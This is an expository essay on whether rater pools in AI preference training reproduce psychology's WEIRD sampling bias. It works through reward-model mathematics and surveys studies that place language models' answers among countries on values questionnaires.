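# The WEIRD sampling problem in AI preference data

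## The WEIRD critique in psychology, and the terms needed to apply it to AI

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the acronym in 2010 to describe the societies that supply most of the participants in psychology experiments. They argued that researchers were drawing conclusions about all humans from studies of people in these societies, especially American undergraduates.

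Critics now raise the same objection to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers tune these systems partly on preference data, which record which of several model-written answers a person preferred. The people who make these comparisons, called raters, are far fewer than the people who use the chatbots. If most raters come from WEIRD societies, the tuning may favor answers that suit their tastes and values, wherever the user lives. But the text from which the models first learn has its own skew, so the fact that a chatbot answers survey questions much as an American would is not enough to show that the raters are responsible. Anyone who hopes to fix the problem by hiring different raters needs to know how much of it raters cause.

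### A narrow sample, and an unusual one

The psychologists' case begins with data on who takes part in studies. Arnett (2008), in *The neglected 95%*, analyzed articles in six premier journals of the American Psychological Association. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, report his figures for 2003 to 2007: 68% of research subjects came from the United States, and 96% came from Western industrialized countries, defined as those in North America and Europe plus Australia and Israel. These countries hold about 12% of the world's population. The American subjects were not representative of the United States either. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67% of American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses, as did 80% of samples from other countries. Henrich and colleagues estimate that a random American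 undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be a research subject as a random person from outside the West.

Later counts show little change. *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, a follow-up to Arnett's survey, puts the American share of samples at a little over 60%, but other English-speaking and Western European countries account for most of the difference, and the majority world supplies only 4 to 5%. Henrich (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *WEIRD*, gives a higher American share, 70%, but a similar one, 5 to 8%, for the countries where some 87% of humanity lives. Many papers don't report enough about their participants to be counted. Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?* cites an analysis of the journal *Psychological Science* in which more than 90% of studies gave no information about participants' socioeconomic status.

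Henrich and colleagues argue that researchers could reasonably generalize from a narrow sample if people hardly differed on the trait in question, or if the sample sat near the middle of the human range, which would make the findings roughly right. But they also claim that, where good comparative data exist, WEIRD people often fall at the ends of the distribution. If so, WEIRD people are close to the worst population psychologists could have chosen for generalizing about humans. *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), an early response on the anthropology blog Neuroanthropology, called the claim about outliers the more controversial proposition. It is also harder to establish, because a survey of journal articles is enough to show that samples are narrow, while showing that WEIRD people are outliers requires evidence for each trait.

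### What varied between societies

The three authors gathered that evidence by reviewing existing experiments in four successively narrower comparisons: industrialized with small-scale societies, Western with non-Western industrialized societies, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. They left out personal values and personality traits, because psychologists already expect those to differ between societies, and kept to traits that most researchers had assumed were universal. The omission matters for AI, where much of the evidence concerns values, because the 2010 review cannot show that the values of WEIRD people are extreme.

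The most surprising case was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outward. In the 1960s Segall, Campbell and Herskovits measured the strength of the illusion in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale, by finding how much longer the shorter-looking line had to be before people judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer. San foragers of the Kalahari needed no detectable difference, so they did not experience the illusion. The undergraduates differed significantly from every other society in the study, while many of the other societies did not differ from one another. Segall's team suggested that growing up around the square corners of modern buildings shapes the visual system in a way that produces the illusion.

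Not all perception varies across cultures. The Perspective Drawing Illusion, which Segall's team also tested, came out much the same everywhere. Replication Index's blog essay *It is OK to be a WEIRD science* goes further and treats basic perception as close to universal. On that account, psychology's trouble began when researchers extended this expectation to love, prejudice and the self.

The results from economic games were messier. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers part of a sum of money to an anonymous responder. If the responder refuses the offer, neither player gets anything. Undergraduates in the United States, Europe and Asia typically offer 40 to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%, even though a purely selfish responder would take any positive amount and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer the minimum. By the mid-1990s researchers were interpreting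 such results as signs of an evolved human sense of fairness. Two linked projects then ran this and similar games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In the second project, American adults made the second-highest average offers, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the Americans gave the most, nearly double what the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia gave.

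Calling Americans "outliers" here therefore means only that they fall near one end of the range, which is why they make a poor standard. The Sursurunga, who are not WEIRD, were as ready as the Americans to punish a stingy offer. Henrich and colleagues grant that none of these measures makes people from industrialized societies unique, and they add that the Tsimane are about as unrepresentative as Americans, but at the opposite end.

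Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but doubt that the games reveal deep psychological differences. Players in different places may instead understand the situation differently. A villager who rarely deals with anonymous strangers may not be playing the game the experimenter has in mind. This is a serious objection to explaining the results by deep psychological differences, but a weaker one to the criticism of narrow sampling, because the undergraduates' behavior was a poor guide to the villagers' under either explanation.

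The review also includes cases where differences between populations do not match the division between WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had undergraduates in various industrialized countries contribute money to a common pot, after which they could pay to punish one another. In about half the samples, many players paid to punish people who had contributed more than they had, and cooperation suffered as a result. Students in Zurich, the United States, Britain and Australia hardly ever did this, but the Chinese sample fitted the Western pattern too.

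### The trouble with the label

Such results add to a long-running complaint that WEIRD is a crude dichotomy. Henrich partly agrees. In his encyclopedia entry, he calls the term a rhetorical device meant to make researchers question their intuitions. He also repeats warnings that he and his co-authors gave from the start, which many researchers have ignored. Researchers should not divide the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, which would be like discovering penguins and then grouping cobras, robins and octopuses together as "non-penguins". They also should not place societies on a single scale from one to the other, or look for a theory in the acronym.

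The label also hides variation on the Western side. Replication Index points out that the standard participant was a white, middle-class American college student. Since France, Germany and Sweden also qualify as WEIRD, the term makes psychology's samples sound more diverse than they were. Samples from other countries can be narrow too. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies at foreign universities recruit mainly educated, well-off and digitally literate people, who are probably among the WEIRDest in their own societies. More than 700 million adults have never attended school, and a sample from India or South Africa can miss most of the country's population.

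Another objection accepts the narrow samples and faults only what researchers claim from them. Replication Index argues that Western researchers can reasonably ask whether a therapy helps Western patients, but that they should name that population and claim nothing beyond it. Arnett had traced the resistance to his own count to a similar source. In *The neglected 95%, a challenge to psychology's philosophy of science*, Arnett (2009) replied to four published comments, two for him and two against, and identified American psychology's dominant philosophy of science as the more general problem behind them. In sampling terms, researchers can call a sample skewed only after they name a target population, meaning the people the sample is supposed to describe or represent. Psychologists who wrote about "humans" had implicitly named all humans as their target population.

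### Measuring how far apart societies are

To replace the division between WEIRD and non-WEIRD with a graded measure, researchers need comparable data from many countries. They usually use the World Values Survey. Since 1981, teams of social scientists have given national samples a largely shared questionnaire in successive waves. The questions cover religion, family, work, politics, trust in other people, and which kinds of conduct a person considers justifiable.

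The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed a handful of these questions into a two-dimensional chart, the cultural map, which is easy to read but leaves out most of the questionnaire. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects answers about the importance of God, obedience in children, national pride, abortion and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. People score toward the survival end if they put economic and physical security first, distrust others, report being unhappy, reject homosexuality and would not sign a petition. Each country's point on the map is the average of its respondents. Sweden lies near the secular, self-expressive corner. The United States also scores high on self-expression but is markedly more traditional, so two WEIRD countries can be far apart on the map.

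Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published a measure in 2020 that keeps much more of it. They adapted the fixation index of population genetics, which expresses how much of the genetic variation across two populations lies between them rather than inside them. In the cultural version a survey question takes the place of a gene, and the possible answers take the place of its variants. The idea is easiest to see for one question. Let W be the chance that two people picked at random from the same country give different answers, averaged over the two countries, and let T be the same chance when the countries are pooled in equal parts. Then

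cultural distance = (T − W) / T.

Suppose 80% of people in one country answer yes, and 40% in the other. Two people from the first country disagree with probability 0.32, and two from the second with probability 0.48, so W is 0.40. In the pooled population, 60% say yes, so T is 0.48 and the distance is about 0.17. The distance is 0 if the same share of people says yes in both countries, and 1 if everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no.

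Actual distances, calculated over many questions, are much smaller than 1. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues put Germany at 0.069 from the United States, and the most distant countries in the survey's 2005 and 2010 waves at roughly 0.3. Even at 0.3, most of the variation is within countries, which is a caveat for any claim about "American values". The measure also depends on what the survey asks and usually treats a country as one population. Two countries equally far from the United States may have little in common with each other.

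### Many Labs 2

The best-known evidence against large differences between samples comes from *Many Labs 2*, a replication project by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018). It examined a popular explanation for why an experiment that works in one laboratory fails in another, which is that the people or circumstances differ. The team repeated 28 published findings, testing each in about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. If people and circumstances mattered a great deal, the size of each effect should have varied between sites by more than chance allows.

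The effects tested in *Many Labs 2* mostly varied little across settings. According to its abstract, 11 of the 28 effects varied significantly on one standard test, but only one varied by an amount that the team considered moderate. An exploratory comparison of WEIRD with less WEIRD countries also found little difference, which was significant for 3 of the 28 effects after correction for the number of tests. *Kinds of Replication*, a later article on replication methods, says of the project that "lab or sample hardly mattered". It also cites an analysis of 68 effects from similar multi-laboratory studies, most of which showed small or zero variation.

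This is good evidence against blaming a failed replication on its location. As Gervais (2021) observes in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, it becomes hard to dismiss a failed replication from Topeka on the grounds that the original study took place in Toledo. It is much weaker evidence about how people differ across the world, mainly because of who took part. The sites volunteered, their participants came from universities and an online labor platform, and 39% of those participants were in the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues calculated that the average site lay at a cultural distance of 0.055 from the United States, which is less than Germany's. Some participants at foreign sites were migrants, who made up as much as 61% of the sample in the United Arab Emirates.

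The choice of effects is another limit. Klein's team did not choose them based on a theory of how they should differ between cultures, and about half failed to replicate, so there may have been no effect to vary. One of the original studies examined what people in the United States and Hong Kong associate with living in the north or south of a city. The replication extended it to other countries, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect rich and poor districts to lie in the same directions everywhere. They also criticize how the project sorted countries. Klein's team scored each country on the five WEIRD traits, combined the scores, and split the list at the mean. This put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay and Costa Rica in the other group.

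Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used simulations to test whether Many Labs 2 could have detected cultural differences if they existed. Each simulated study had 60 samples, distributed across countries as in the project, and an effect that was of typical size in the United States and shrank in proportion to cultural distance. The project's WEIRD comparison detected the difference only 28% of the time when the effect vanished in the most distant countries, and 4% of the time when it halved there. The actual rate of 3 in 28, or 11%, falls between the two, and they conclude that it is consistent with at least a moderate influence of culture. That conclusion assumes that effects shrink steadily with cultural distance from the United States, which is one possibility among many.

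Heine, Norenzayan and Henrich co-wrote this critique, so it is partly a defense of their own thesis. They and their colleagues reanalyzed the data with cultural distance in place of the WEIRD split. The effects of culture grew slightly, but the conclusions of Many Labs 2 stayed substantially the same, which does not help the thesis. The data included so few participants from distant societies that a better measure of culture could improve the test only to a limited extent. The claim that WEIRD people are outliers therefore still rests on comparative studies of particular traits. These studies support it well for some traits, but it should not be assumed for the rest.

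### Where people enter the training of a chat model

Researchers, including Henrich, have since extended the critique to language models. A psychology experiment draws on people once, as subjects, but developers of a chat model draw on people at several stages, and the sample can be skewed at each one.

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. The human sample at this stage is the people who wrote the text. Developers then train the base model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Hired writers produce some of these examples, and other models produce many of the rest.

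The next stage, preference optimization, uses human raters. The model generates two or more responses to a prompt, a rater marks the one they prefer, and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. The raters whose judgments make up a dataset are its rater pool. Many developers first use the dataset to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly raters would score a response, and then train the chat model to produce responses with high predicted scores. A modest number of human judgments can therefore guide training on many responses that no rater reads. Other methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the recorded comparisons.

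Developers can also use a language model instead of human raters, with or without a reward model, and they call the resulting labels AI feedback. People still influence these labels, because someone decides what the labeling model should look for, and the model acquired its tendencies from human text and, often, from earlier human ratings.

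## How the sampling argument applies to preference data

Training on preference data involves the kind of inference that Henrich and his co-authors criticized in psychology, from a few people to everybody. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, point out that machine learning takes labels from a relatively small group of people and applies them to a much broader population, and that developers usually treat the people who supply the labels as interchangeable. For preference data, the argument runs like this:

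1. A preference dataset records the choices of some people, its rater pool.
2. Developers train a model that generalizes from those choices to cases outside the dataset.
3. Developers or researchers present the result as "human preference".
4. If the raters' preferences differ from those of the target population, the result is wrong about that population.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) list three ways of generalizing from preference data: from the rated answers to new answers, from the prompts in the dataset to other prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population of users. They define the quantity of interest as the probability that a person drawn at random from the target population prefers one answer to another. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the usual justification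 for the standard statistical model also assumes a rater drawn at random from the population. In practice, developers and contractors hire the raters they can get, who are not a random sample of the world's chatbot users.

The sampling argument applies separately to the people who wrote the training text and to the raters, and these two samples may be skewed in different directions. Smart and colleagues note that most data annotation workers live in the Global South, while the text that language models learn from comes largely from WEIRD populations. Their observation about workers covers labeling of all kinds, not only preference rating.

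### From choices to a reward gap

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score, its reward, and the difference between two rewards determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. For answers A and B to the same prompt,

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

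If p stands for that probability, rearranging gives

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. The gap is 0 if raters split evenly, about 0.41 if 60% prefer A, and about 2.2 if 90% do. It is negative if most prefer B. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both rewards changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows.

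Developers fit the rewards by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With enough comparisons of A and B, and no constraints on the scores, the gap between the two fitted scores equals the log-odds of the share of raters who chose A. The formula uses no information about who those raters were. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for individual raters, describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no actual person.

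Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority a little and badly hurts the poorer students, who needed the advice to see how they could afford college. The raters are the chatbot's own customers, so they could represent its users perfectly. Pooling their preferences can still harm a minority without sampling error, because a choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

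### When a skewed pool matters

Sampling error comes on top of that. Suppose there are two groups of people. Let s be group 1's share of the sample and t its share of the target population, and let p1 and p2 be the proportions of group 1 and group 2 who prefer answer A. The pooled rate is s × p1 + (1 − s) × p2 in the sample and t × p1 + (1 − t) × p2 in the target population. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

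pooled error = (s − t) × (p1 − p2).

In an invented example, a user has a job offer in another city, but their parents want them to stay. Answer A advises the user to follow their ambitions, and answer B advises them to put their parents first. In group 1, 70% of people prefer A, compared with 20% in group 2. Group 1 makes up 80% of the raters but only 20% of the target population. Overall, 60% of raters prefer A, compared with 30% of the target population. This error of 30 percentage points is the difference in group 1's share (0.6) multiplied by the difference between the groups' preference rates (0.5). The reward gap between A and B is +0.41 when it should be −0.85, so the reward model ranks A above B even though most of the target population prefers B.

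Now suppose that the prompt is about mending a bicycle tire, and that 80% of group 1 and 75% of group 2 prefer A. The same lopsided pool gives 79%, against 76% in the target population, so the imbalance hardly matters here, though the same pool can be badly misleading for another prompt. Critics therefore have to show both that the pool's makeup differs from the target population's and that the groups disagree about the answers in question. Evidence about who the raters are can establish only the first point.

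Hiring more raters through the same channels does not help, because a larger sample only estimates the same 60% more precisely. Recruiting the groups in the correct proportions may not be enough either, because the formula assumes that the raters from each group resemble the rest of that group. The educated, well-off people whom psychologists recruit abroad often differ from the rest of their group. If the available raters from group 2 preferred A 50% of the time instead of 20%, a pool with the correct 20/80 split would still give 54% instead of 30%.

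A dataset also samples prompts and answers, and these can be unrepresentative too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports simulations that varied the mix of raters and the mix of content in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Changing the content moved the sample further from the target than changing the raters did. The comparison used statistical distance, though, and a large distance between sample and target does not necessarily mean a large error in the ratings.

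### What the base model adds

The reward gap alone does not determine how often the finished model gives answer A. In the standard form of preference optimization, developers also penalize the model for drifting away from the one they started with. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the best possible compromise between high rewards and little drift. For two answers it reduces to

tuned odds = base odds × exp(reward weight × reward gap),

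where the odds are the model's chance of giving A divided by its chance of giving B. The reward weight controls how hard training pushes toward high rewards. The "base" here is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the base odds reflect the example answers as well as the original text.

Halpern and colleagues use β for the reward weight, but many papers, including Rafailov and colleagues', use it for the inverse, so a smaller β gives the reward more weight. Rafailov and colleagues' default β of 0.1 corresponds to a reward weight of 10, and the 0.5 they used for summarizing text to a weight of 2.

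Suppose that in the invented example the base model favors the ambitious advice, A, by nine to one. The table shows the chance that the tuned model chooses A over B with the original 80/20 pool and with a 20/80 pool that matches the target population.

| Reward weight | 80/20 pool | 20/80 pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 93% | 79% |
| 2 | 95% | 62% |
| 5 | 99% | 12% |
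| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

With a weight of 1, replacing the skewed pool with a representative one lowers A only from 93% to 79%, even though 70% of the target population prefers B. Someone who ran this experiment might conclude that raters hardly matter. With a weight of 5, the same replacement lowers A from about 99% to 12%, and they would conclude the opposite. Because the base model prefers A, the model trained on the representative pool also favors A until the weight reaches about 2.6.

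Changing the pool divides the odds of A by 3.5 at a weight of 1 and by about 525 at a weight of 5, whatever the base model. But a 3.5-fold change in odds is much easier to see in a model that starts out undecided, where it takes A from 60% to 30%.

None of the results for the representative pool in the table equals 30%, the share of the target population that prefers A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why. This kind of training penalizes the model for drifting from the base model. It reproduces the raters' proportions if the penalty's weight is 1 and the base model is neutral between the answers, but real base models are not neutral. The mismatch persists even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, a 51% majority would get its preferred answer every time.

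These figures describe the ideal endpoint of training. Developers may stop earlier, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it, as Xiao and colleagues note. In practice, the reward gap also reflects more than the raters' choices, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. On a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The people who wrote the language model's training text can therefore influence both the base odds and the reward gap, so attributing the whole gap to the raters overstates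 their influence.

### Where the comparison with psychology fails

Survey researchers usually want respondents' own opinions, whereas raters work under instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which surveys what raters believe, from prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a single belief set by the guidelines. It argues that most projects have never chosen between the two, so their datasets serve neither purpose well.

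The choice affects whether a representative sample is desirable. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about a matter of fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that raters must be representative to have authority, and that a representative pool is also the natural way to find out what a community thinks. But if the raters merely stand in for the designers, complaints about representation are misplaced. In the error formula, the designers are then the target population.

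If raters followed detailed instructions perfectly, p1 and p2 would be equal and the makeup of the pool would not matter. The data could still be skewed by the people who wrote the instructions. Smart and colleagues raise the possibility of an "inverse WEIRD" effect, in which people outside WEIRD societies label material from WEIRD societies using categories that the instructions impose. Recruiting raters from other places might then change the data very little.

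Most instructions leave more room for interpretation than that. OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Two groups could then choose differently because they read the question differently, much as Baumard and Sperber suspected of players in the economic games. In that case, a clearer question might help more than a different sample.

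Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt that every rating expresses a preference. In their analysis of two rating datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Political scientists documented the same weakness in opinion polls in the 1960s. This weakness makes any measured difference between groups of raters harder to interpret.

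A more distinctive feature of preference data is that a model writes the responses that raters compare. If every response to the question about the job offer starts from the user's own ambitions, raters who would have told the user to stay with their parents cannot express that view, no matter how many of them the developer hires.

The rewards also depend on which candidate answers are compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters disagree, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often raters prefer it to the other candidates on average. Take the 80/20 pool, in which 60% prefer A to B, and add a third answer, C, a clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below B. Raters prefer A to each of the other answers 60% of the time, but they prefer B to A 40% of the time and B to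 C 100% of the time, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the higher reward, although no rater has changed their mind and most still prefer A. A model that generates many versions of the same advice can produce this situation by accident.

The last difference is that a survey describes a population, while developers build a chat model to act and often do not want it to copy the distribution of opinion. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. For questions of fact, expert raters may be better than representative ones. The job offer has no correct answer of that kind, yet a tuned model may still give nearly everyone the same advice. If the base model favors neither answer, a reward weight of 5 turns a 60/40 split among raters in favor of A into an 88% chance that the tuned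 model answers A.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers described whose preferences they had used, as critics ask psychologists to do with their samples. They wrote that the preferences came from particular hired labelers, whose choices depended partly on the instructions and on being paid, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask. Disclosing this corrects the description of the data, but users elsewhere still get the same model.

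## Where language models fall on tests of values, morals and thinking style

To find out whose views a chat model's answers resemble, researchers have mostly given models questionnaires and tasks designed for people and compared the results with data from many countries. Because these tests examine the finished model, they can show that its answers are skewed but not why.

### The World Values Survey, answered by GPT

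*Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Henrich, was one of the early large comparisons. Its title is a complaint about technical reports that compare models with "humans" without specifying which ones. The team used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022) and kept the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They then put the questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampling 1,000 answers to each to capture variation and roughly match the size of a country's sample. After data cleaning, 262 variables remained. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of model evaluation, identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

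A cluster analysis, which groups populations with similar answers, put GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. Uruguay's closeness fits poorly with the description of GPT's psychology as "WEIRD", since Many Labs 2 had counted Uruguay among the less WEIRD countries.

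The main analysis had two steps. For each country, the team correlated the average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables, which gave one number for how closely GPT resembled that country. They then compared this number with the country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations. The correlation was −.70, so resemblance fell as cultural distance grew, and distance accounted for about half of the variation between countries. (The paper's abstract attaches this figure to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey.)

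GPT's resemblance to a country's people also rose with the country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (a correlation of .85), the logarithm of its national income per person (.85), and the share of its population online (.69). The first two correlations are stronger than the one with cultural distance, so saying that GPT answers like people in rich countries describes the data at least as well as saying that it answers like people who are culturally close to Americans.

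Neither description means that GPT answers like a typical American. The team also ran a principal components analysis, which looks for the few dimensions along which answers vary most. On the first two dimensions, which covered 34.3% of the variation, GPT again fell near the WEIRD countries. On the third and fourth, it was an outlier among all the populations. Atari and colleagues conclude that GPT is unlike any human population but is closest to the WEIRD ones. The −.70 correlation shows only that GPT resembles some countries more than others, not how closely it matches any of them.

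The team thought the training text was the most likely cause and also called for more diverse annotators. They did not test whether the text or the annotators were responsible.

### Thinking style

One of two psychological tasks the same team gave GPT was the triad task, in which a person sees three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and says which two belong together. Pairing hair with beard groups them by kind, which psychologists call analytic thinking. Pairing hair with shampoo groups them by how they are used together, which psychologists call holistic thinking. People in WEIRD societies choose the analytic pair more often. Atari and colleagues ran 20 triads 1,100 times and compared GPT with 31 human populations. Its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

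The second task was a version of "Who am I?", which people in WEIRD societies tend to answer with personal traits ("I am hard-working") and others more often with roles and family ties. The team asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete "I am", again 1,100 times, and it mostly listed personal traits. GPT was therefore describing the average person rather than itself, and it described that person as WEIRD, although most people are not.

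The triad result has not held up well. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten triads mixed with ten filler items and found the opposite: the models chose the holistic pair about 87% and 85% of the time, more than the average in most Chinese provinces in an earlier study. Changing the prompt wording and sampling randomness made little difference. But the two teams used different triads and instructions, and something in those differences apparently moved a model from one end of the human range to the other.

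The team also gave the models two questionnaires, one measuring how far people see themselves as independent and the other how far they see themselves as bound up with others. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-3.5 averaged 6.98 for independence, against a human norm of 4.73, and 5.85 for interdependence, against a norm of 4.81. A respondent that agrees with most statements would score high on both, whatever its "culture".

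Tests of newer models have not settled the question. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, with ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each task 100 times per model in English and in Chinese. GPT-4o was more holistic on the triads (8.10 against 6.04). The prompt's language made no difference overall, but ERNIE was less holistic in Chinese than in English, the reverse of what its designers' culture would suggest. When asked in English how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs, which is more uniform than any human sample.

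Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that both GPT and ERNIE gave more holistic and interdependent answers in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this finding. Results on thinking style change direction from one study to the next, so they give little support to the claim that models reason like people in WEIRD societies. The evidence on values is more consistent.

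### Opinion polls

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a larger set of questions, GlobalOpinionQA, from 353 World Values Survey items and 2,203 items from the Pew Research Center's international polls. The team worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models. Most of the model's training text was in English, and its human feedback came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Anthropic had also trained it with AI feedback guided by written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

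Instead of sampling answers, the team recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, and compared these probabilities with the proportions of a country's respondents who chose each one. For each question,

similarity = 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance,

where the distance is 0 if the two sets of proportions are identical and grows as they overlap less. A country's score is its average over all the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

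As with GPT-3.5, the population most similar to the model could still answer very differently from it. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. If these were the only two options, and the distance ran from 0 to 1, the similarity would be about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. The model is closer to the Americans, but it does not reproduce the division among them.

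The team also asked the questions in two other ways. First, they translated them into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but this did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians. Second, they asked how someone from a named country would respond, which changed the answers much more.

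Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This is evidence against the raters causing most of the skew, but the result covers one early model and appears in a footnote without figures.

### Positions on the cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used only the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, so they could plot models on it among 107 countries and territories. The final version covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. The team told each model to answer as "an average human being" and, for all but the oldest, averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. All the prompts were in English.

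| Model | Nearest countries (distance) | Farthest country (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58), Denmark (0.74) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97), New Zealand (0.98) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28), Iceland (0.31) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21), Netherlands (0.45) | Jordan (4.10) |

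An American company made all of these models, but the United States is not among the three nearest countries for any of them. Text or ratings from secular, liberal Americans could pull a model toward Sweden even without Nordic text or raters, because the US average includes many religious and traditional people.

All five models scored high on self-expression values, such as tolerance and concern for the environment. Their scores on the axis from traditional to secular values varied, with no trend over time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average, and GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular. Tao and colleagues suggest that feedback from human raters, which OpenAI introduced between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo, may have caused that shift. If so, the feedback would explain GPT-3.5-turbo's secular lean but not the self-expression values that GPT-3 already showed. The evidence for their explanation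 is thin, because OpenAI had already tuned the tested version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and has published little about what else changed between models.

Later work has applied the method to other developers' models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a systematic skew in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that fell in the map's Catholic European zone and varied much less than those of human respondents. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds the map with 88 countries to examine whether such measurements are valid.

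### Asking for another country's answer

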